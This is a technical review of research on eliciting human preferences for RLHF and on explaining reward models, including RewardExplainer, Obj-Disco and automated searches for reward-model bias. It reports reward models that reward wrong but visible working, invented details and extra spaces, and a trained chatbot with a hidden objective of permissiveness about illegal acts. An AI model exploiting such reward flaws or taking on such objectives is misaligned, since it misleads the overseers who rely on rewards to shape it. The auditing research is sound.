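In every control group, choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return. The standard assumption that people judge by partial return therefore described untrained people poorly, though a few words in the question raised agreement with it by ten percentage points. Wording the question around regret made no measurable difference, perhaps because people were already judging in roughly that way.

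Training in regret did not carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the reason. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also gave a lower rating to their ability to work out the quantity they had been trained in, at 4.6 compared with 6.0.

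In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random exit. Regret then differs from a third account, the change in expected return, which gives the agent credit for good luck. In the researchers' lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is still a mistake. They wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage choices based on the change in expected return. The question significantly shifted choices towards regret instead, so designers should test their wording.

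The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest because most of the tests treat nearly 500 choices by about ten people as independent. The researchers also excluded people who failed a quiz on the game or preferred hitting a sheep. In the main training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may therefore have taught people the game as well as a way of comparing clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think such effects were small, because each account best fitted the choices of the group trained in it.

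### What the algorithm learned from the choices

The researchers fitted reward functions to subsets of each group's choices and calculated the best policy for each function. They called a policy near-optimal if, under the true reward function, it closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between random and perfect play. In eight of the ten comparisons, the intervention produced near-optimal policies more often than the control condition did. In the game with tunnels, the regret question helped only when the algorithm had more data. These comparisons were judged from graphs, without statistical tests. One of the improvements came from regret training in the new game, where people's choices had not measurably changed.

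The biggest exception was training in partial return within the same game. People trained this way followed the rule much more closely than the control group, yet the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their choices. This is probably because most clips lasted exactly three moves, and choices between equally long clips cannot show whether the van loses or gains 1 point per move. If it gains points by moving, it has an incentive never to reach its destination. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can provide the missing information. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, labelled by computer, the algorithm learned near-optimal reward functions more often from every group's data.

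In the experiment that displayed partial returns, these informative pairs made up about 46 per cent of the data from people who saw the returns, but only 21 per cent of the control data. Some of the improvement in the learned reward functions may therefore have come from the pairs instead of the display.

The algorithm did learn good reward functions when it assumed partial return but people had been trained to judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers a possible explanation. Under this mismatch, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. An agent can behave well under such a function, but inspecting it could badly mislead a designer. If the function matched the optimal advantage exactly, a perfectly timed delivery would earn the cart 0, like any other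 ideal move, and only mistakes would have a non-zero value.

Participants could not have noticed this, because they never saw the reward functions learned from their choices. The quiz covered the game rules participants had been taught, and nobody tested whether they understood what the algorithm had learned.

### Adjusting people to the algorithm

One objection is that software should adapt to people, instead of people being trained to answer as an algorithm expects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's underlying reward function unchanged and influence only how the person uses it to choose. On this view, the cart's designer could sincerely prefer clip A for its immediate result and clip B for its planning, but needs to know which comparison the software will assume.

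The reply is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. The researchers gave participants a scoring system and didn't measure whether the participants' own values changed. Those trained in partial return in the original game also had doubts about the rule, rating how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. Someone setting a real objective might follow such a rule while thinking that the other clip was better.

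The reply also depends on people having a settled reward function before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, especially for judgements about values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves compare preference collection to survey design, and cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. If no settled preference exists, the wording of a question may help create one. This is probably a minor concern for getting a van to its destination, but a serious one for deciding what counts as respectful behaviour.

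### Comparing groups of behaviours

Judging clips two at a time is slow and shows people little of what an agent can do. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that displays many behaviours at once. The software groups recorded behaviours by similarity, combines these groups into larger ones, and shows the result as a circular chart. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and the outer rings represent larger and larger groups. Clicking a segment opens its videos in a second panel, where the user can arrange two groups of clips, remove any that don't fit, and choose the better group.

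Coloured lines across the chart connect behaviours the user has already compared, and grey lines mark suggested new comparisons. To choose the suggestions, the software trains three reward models on the same answers and looks for where their predictions differ. It favours groups of similar size with a lot of disagreement between them and little within each.

One decision produces several training pairs. If the groups contain 8 and 5 clips, the software forms 8 pairs and uses every clip at least once. The researchers also tried using all possible pairs, which would be 40 here, but the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

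Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and the standard one, for 21 minutes each. They taught Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, by following written instructions to prefer clips in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and to use its height to break ties.

| Average | Standard pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
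| Share of training pairs in the wrong order | 12.8% | 10.8% |

The group interface also produced 86.7 per cent more training pairs, but each decision could generate several pairs, so people did not necessarily make more decisions.

Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. The group interface led to the better agent in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would win at least seven sessions about 17 per cent of the time. Reward also varied between training runs. In the researchers' simulations of the same robot, its standard deviation across five runs with standard comparisons was 471, more than the difference of 395 between the two interfaces.

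According to the abstract, the approach raises final returns by 69 per cent, but this figure comes from simulated users in six tasks. These users chose groups of behaviours by their true average reward, whereas real users see only abstract segments in the chart until they open the videos. When the simulated users provided the same number of training pairs with each method, the advantage over standard comparisons was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

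The interface seems to work for teaching unusual objectives. The researchers themselves used it to teach Hopper a double backflip in 34 minutes, with 1,032 training pairs. In the user study, participants rated it more efficient and more useful than the standard interface, but harder to use. The participant whose session produced the best agent called it "more cognitively demanding".

Users could not inspect the objective they were producing. Kompatscher and colleagues hid the predicted rewards so that users would rely on their own preferences. This keeps the answers independent, but it also prevents people from noticing when the reward model has their preferences wrong. Users could review their past choices and watch new clips after each round of training, but these gave only indirect evidence of what the reward model had learned. Revealing the predictions after each answer might let people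 notice errors without influencing that answer. The researchers checked people's choices against the task's true reward, but did not test whether anyone understood the learned one.

### Turning a conversation into a reward function

Comparisons record what people prefer but not why. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that asks for reasons and uses the resulting conversation as the reward function. They published a shorter account in 2025 as *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. The system works in three stages:

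1. The user names a value, such as respect. The software sorts a large pool of recorded trajectories into groups and shows a typical one from each. For each, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
2. A language model suggests which features the user seems to be relying on and proposes others to consider. The user responds and can go back to explain the examples again.
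3. The language model judges further trajectories, and the user explains the one it is least certain about.

The software calculates the uncertainty from the probabilities that the language model assigns to its two possible answers:

U(τ) = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02.

The finished reward function scores new trajectories with a language model instead of weights. The model's input is a description of the environment, the whole conversation and a text version of the trajectory. The reward is 1 if the model rates "respectful" as the more likely answer and 0 otherwise. This format can capture rules about the order of events. For example, some participants cared whether an agent collected rubbish before it picked apples.

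In one study, 21 people defined respect for an agent that picks apples in a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. In the other, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these scenarios to test the reward functions and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

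| | Respect (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to label 50 scenarios | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

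The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points for respect (p = 0.002) and 12 for the dilemmas (p = 0.05), given as "9-12%" in the 2025 abstract. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the reward functions still made many mistakes. Blair and colleagues identify the language model as GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 but as GPT-3.5 in 2025. Both are far weaker than current models, which might well do better with the same conversations.

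The dialogue needed only a few examples, but it did not save time. At the average pace, labelling 30 scenarios took about eight minutes for respect and seven for the dilemmas. For the dilemmas, the network trained on those labels was much more accurate than the reward function from an 18-minute conversation. The dialogue had a clearer advantage for respect, because people disagreed more about what the word meant. They used 12 different features to judge it, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Predictions based on everyone's pooled labels were no better than guessing.

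### What reflection added

In interviews, several participants said that the examples and the language model's suggestions had changed or refined their definition of respect. Others kept their original view. Only 7 of the 21 people in the respect study and 1 of the 9 in the driving study went back to explain the first examples again. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection can help people communicate a preference even when it doesn't change the preference.

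The comparison cannot separate these effects because nobody used a version of the system without reflection. According to the 2024 account, the researchers instead built the baseline from each person's explanations before the reflection stage, so it also lacked the later explanation of an uncertain example. But the 2025 account describes a baseline that includes examples of both kinds. If the 2024 account is correct, some of the gain may have come from the extra example.

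The test labels also came after the dialogue. If the conversation changed someone's idea of respect, the baseline was predicting new judgements from old explanations and would look worse for that reason alone. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a version with or without reflection and have them label scenarios before and after. It could show whether the language model had uncovered people's values or influenced them.

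Users could inspect more of their objective here than with either kind of comparison. The language model generated a plain-language summary of the features they seemed to care about, which they could correct. However, this summary was only a guess made partway through the conversation. The final reward depended on how the model interpreted the whole conversation, and people could not reliably tell from their own words how it would evaluate a new case. The studies did not train any agents. An agent trained on such a reward function could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so Blair and colleagues suggest alternating between training and further feedback.

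The researchers asked participants whether they felt they had given the system a good understanding of their decisions, but did not test whether participants understood the system's decisions. They could have tested this by asking each participant to predict the language model's verdicts on the same 20 test scenarios.

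## Describing a language model's reward model in words

Developers also use reward models to train chatbots. The reward model takes a user's prompt and a complete answer and returns one number, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher numbers. A designer can't list the model's features and weights because it is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, few of which have a meaning anyone could name.

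*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One answer showed the algebra in steps and ended with v = 24. Another gave only v = 4, with 95 per cent confidence. Both are wrong, since v is −1. RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, scored the first answer 4.812 and the second 2.391. The scores don't show whether the model rewarded the steps, the length or the tone, or mistook the first answer for a correct one.

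A heat map doesn't work here either, because nobody can list every possible answer. Researchers have instead tried to describe in words what a reward model rewards. Language models can write these descriptions easily, so most of the work is checking whether they are accurate.

### Checking a description by rewriting answers

Suppose a designer suspects that a reward model favours cheerful answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy answers could mislead. If the gloomy answers also contain more typos, the comparison measures the effect of typos too. It is better to change only the cheerfulness of an answer and score it again. A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to change other things as well.

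Reber and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They took reviews that began with a vowel, which should not affect the score, and added typos to 30 per cent of the words. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A designer who compared only the two scores would conclude that the reward model penalises opening vowels by 2 points.

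To fix this, they rewrote the review a second time so that it began with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them gave the right answer, a difference of zero. The method works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add a separate amount to the reward. With real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of averages suggested. A designer who relied on the averages could spend weeks correcting a bias that came mostly from the data.

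### RewardExplainer's two tests

RewardExplainer is a language model that writes descriptions of a particular reward model. It receives a prompt and two answers, is told which scored higher, and writes a few short statements about what the higher-scoring answer does. To test a statement, a second language model adds the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both new versions. The statement passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

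For the equation, the scores changed as follows.

| Statement | Weaker answer with the behaviour added (2.391 before) | Stronger answer with the behaviour removed (4.812 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the solution step by step | 3.703 | 1.226 |
| Restates the equation before solving it | 3.110 | 4.343 |
| Simplifies each step before the next | 3.188 | 3.812 |

All three statements pass, and the first has the largest effect. Without its steps, the higher-scoring answer scores less than the other answer did originally. This shows the designer that the reward model gives credit for visible working even when the working is wrong, which is worrying. RewardExplainer describes only the differences between two answers, so none of the statements mentions that both answers are wrong.

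The rewriting model is instructed to make the smallest possible edit and not to fix mistakes, but an edit can still change more than the behaviour being tested. In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly, and a muddled answer implied that cattle have wings but cannot fly. To test the statement "Directly answers the question before providing additional context", the rewriting model put a plain denial at the start. The reward model's score rose from 0.297 to 3.031, but this may be because the answer was clearer, not because it came first.

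### How the tests train the explainer

In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o wrote statements for 4,825 pairs of answers, and a much smaller model learned to imitate them. In the second, the smaller model wrote four sets of statements for each of another 4,000 pairs, and the software tested the statements. For each pair, the statements that passed both tests formed a "chosen" list, and an equal number of the others formed a "rejected" list.

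The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on such pairs of lists by minimising

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the explainer writes a list, π₀ is the same probability before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the explainer may move from π₀. The expression is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with each return replaced by a measure of how much more likely the explainer has become to write the list. The reward model's scores determine the choices, so no person has to judge the statements.

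He and colleagues evaluated the result on 300 new pairs, with three statements for each. The table gives percentages for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3. The first row shows an earlier method that picks from a preset list of attributes, such as clarity.

| Source of the statements | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both | Predicted the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes | 27 | 28 | 21 | 74 |
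| GPT-4o | 46 | 44 | 36 | 75 |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 45 | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 65 | 59 | 48 | 92 |

Training the small model to imitate GPT-4o brought it roughly to GPT-4o's level, and further training with the test results took it well past that. The best explainer passed both tests 13 percentage points more often than GPT-4o for this reward model, the largest gain of the three, and 6 or 7 points more often for the other two. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might write better statements without special training.

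The last column measures less than you would expect from its name, because RewardExplainer is told which answer scored higher. A separate language model reads one statement and the two answers in random order, then picks the answer that fits the statement better. The prediction is correct if that answer scored higher. A statement can therefore lead to a correct prediction by accurately describing the higher-scoring answer, even if the behaviour it describes had no effect on the score.

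### What it means that half the statements fail

Forty-eight per cent of the best explainer's statements about FsfairX-LLaMA3 passed both tests, about 27 per cent passed only one, and about 25 per cent passed neither. Some of the statements that failed a test must be false, but a true statement can fail too.

One reason is the side effect that Reber and colleagues found. Suppose the rewriting model polishes every answer it edits, which raises the score by 2. A behaviour with no effect of its own would then pass when added and fail when removed. Requiring a statement to pass both tests excludes such false statements, but it also rejects a behaviour that earns 1 point by itself, because removing it would change the score by −1 + 2 = +1. Polishing may also be why more statements passed when added than when removed. In other cases, a behaviour may matter in one answer but not the other, or may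 be impossible to remove with a small edit. The percentages fit a total of 900 statements, so those that the software could not test apparently count as failures.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a statement is accurate either, because any change in the score in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, a quarter of the statements would pass both tests. He et al. do not report how often an arbitrary edit would pass.

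Although 92 per cent of statements point to the right answer, only 48 per cent pass both tests, so at least 43 per cent point to the right answer but fail a test. These statements sound like good reasons, and a designer could not tell them from the ones that passed by their wording. An interface could print the two score changes beside each statement, but it would then have to run the rewrites every time, which the trained explainer is meant to avoid.

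### From single answers to a summary

A designer needs to know what a reward model favours in general. He et al. collected statements about RM-Mistral-7B from 100 pairs, grouped similar ones and had a language model merge them into 15 general preferences. According to one, the reward model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, while according to two others it favours added background and longer explanations. All three may be true of different prompts, but the list has no weights, so a designer can't tell which preference is stronger when they conflict. The researchers don't describe any rewriting tests of the merged statements.

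The researchers used individual statements to repair reward models. For each model, they took pairs of answers that it ranked differently from people and kept the statements that passed both tests. For RM-Mistral-7B, they condensed these statements into six suspect habits, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. GPT-4o then rewrote answers that people had rejected so that they showed each habit, and further training taught the reward model to keep scoring those answers low.

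Training on the targeted data raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent on a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than the targeting. The targeted data made a clearer difference on a second benchmark, of biased judgements, where it produced a gain of 5.5 points, compared with 1.1 for ordinary data. Language models did nearly all the steps, so the statements were useful without any designer having to understand them.

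### Recovering objectives from training checkpoints

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from the chatbot that a reward model has trained. Their system, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the chatbot saved at intervals during training. It looks for a short list of objectives whose weighted sum approximates the reward:

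reward ≈ w₁ × (score on objective 1) + w₂ × (score on objective 2) + …

The objectives are phrases of five to ten words, and a language model scores each answer on each of them. The result resembles the linear reward functions of simple agents, with phrases as features. Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time:

1. Take 100 random prompts and keep the 25 for which the current list predicts the reward worst.
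2. Show a language model how the chatbot's answers to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, three prompts at a time, and ask which objectives would explain the changes.
3. Fit the weights with each proposed objective added, using the earlier checkpoints, and pick the objective that gives the smallest error on the last one.
4. Keep it only if other language models score answers on it in nearly the same way, and if the chatbot's average score follows a simple curve over training.
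5. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The first step directs the search to rewards the list doesn't yet explain. Suppose the list contains only "more detail", which predicts a reward of 0.6 for each of two equally detailed answers. If a recipe gets 0.6 and instructions for forging a cheque get 0.8, 0.2 of the second reward is unexplained, so the next round will concentrate on prompts like the forgery request.

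To test a finished list, Chen and colleagues trained a new chatbot on the list and had the original reward model score its answers:

Model-Fit = (average reward of the chatbot trained on the list) / (average reward of the chatbot trained on the original reward)

Obj-Disco's Model-Fit exceeded 0.9 in every setting, with open reward models and with artificial rewards made from three known objectives. The abstract describes this as capturing more than 90 per cent of reward behaviour, which overstates the result because the ratio ignores how much reward the chatbot earned before training. If an untrained chatbot already earned 0.8 and a fully trained one earned 1, a Model-Fit of 0.9 would mean that the list had produced half the improvement.

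### An unwanted objective

A list of objectives can also fit well overall but omit the one a designer most needs to see. Chen and colleagues examined this with an open reward model intended to promote helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco returned three objectives for a chatbot trained with that model: specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08).

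A language model checked the results of 34 repeated runs of the analysis for unwanted objectives. Obj-Disco found at least one such objective in 20 of the 34 runs (59 per cent). A simpler method, in which a language model listed all the objectives at once, found none, although it had sometimes come close to Obj-Disco on Model-Fit in other settings. Choosing prompts at random in the first step reduced Obj-Disco's rate to 32 per cent (p = 0.051). Selecting from 15 objectives prepared in advance gave a rate of 44 per cent, which was not significantly worse than the open search.

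A designer who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore have a 41 per cent chance of seeing no warning. With three independent runs, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent, but the designer would have to reconcile the lists, which can disagree. The run above returned greater permissiveness about illegal acts, but another returned more prejudiced language together with "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", which had a weight of 0.03.

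Obj-Disco also describes only what the chatbot learned. If the reward model favours something that never appeared in the chatbot's answers during training, the checkpoints don't show it. RewardExplainer doesn't need a trained chatbot, but it likewise can't detect a preference for something missing from the pairs of answers it receives.

### Whether people can understand and use the descriptions

He and colleagues used language models to judge the quality of their statements and report no experiments with people. Chen and colleagues ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, but recruited no designers for any of them.

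The study that came closest to testing understanding had 20 participants. They saw four examples of how the chatbot's answers had changed during training and picked the matching objective from four descriptions. They were right 40 per cent of the time with examples selected by Obj-Disco and 26 per cent of the time with random examples. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

Another 15 people scored answers on the discovered objectives, using a scoring guide and sample answers. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the language model's, so each set of scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The weights apply to the language model's scores, so a designer who understands "clarity" somewhat differently will misjudge what the reward model favours, even if the list is accurate.

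The third study tested the list itself. Sixteen people saw an answer from the original chatbot and chose which of four other answers was most similar to it. They picked the answer from the chatbot trained on Obj-Disco's list 36 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the chatbot trained on the list written all at once and 21 per cent for the untrained chatbot. This is evidence that the description is faithful, but participants never had to read it.

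Chen and colleagues also edited a description themselves, replacing an objective that favoured detailed accounts of illegal activity with one that discouraged harmful advice, and retrained the chatbot on the edited list. Ten further runs of Obj-Disco found no unwanted objective, which would be very unlikely if the fault were still as easy to detect as before. The edited list had become the reward function, much as a conversation did in the work of Blair and colleagues, so the designer could at least read every objective in it. But the researchers had built the system and knew which objective to change.

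No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a written summary helps designers understand a chatbot's reward model or choose a better one. The closest are the robot-teaching study in *Asking Smarter Questions* and the 2025 experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, which both involve much simpler rewards.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots trained with three open reward models. One chatbot had learned to refuse harmful requests, while another, trained with a smaller reward model from the same family, hedged and added disclaimers. The design of the 2025 experiment would work well for testing whether summaries like these help designers. Researchers could ask designers to pick a reward model for a given product, with or without the summaries, and then to predict which of two new answers each reward model would score higher.

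Such a study should include descriptions that are true but too narrow, because designers may act on them too literally. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose and refine descriptions of undesirable preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model. Rewriting tests confirmed 10 of 17 candidates. One candidate was a preference for uncited quotations attributed to a named official in answers about invented events. The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested false details of any kind. Adding them raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, although a language model judge preferred the embellished answer only 16 per cent of the time. A designer who trained the reward model to ignore uncited quotations might leave its preference for other false details in place.

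The same reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words. Wang and colleagues note that a chatbot may never learn this habit, because it would rarely write that way and so would rarely be rewarded for it. A designer with a list of confirmed faults still has to work out which ones are likely to affect the chatbot's behavior after training.
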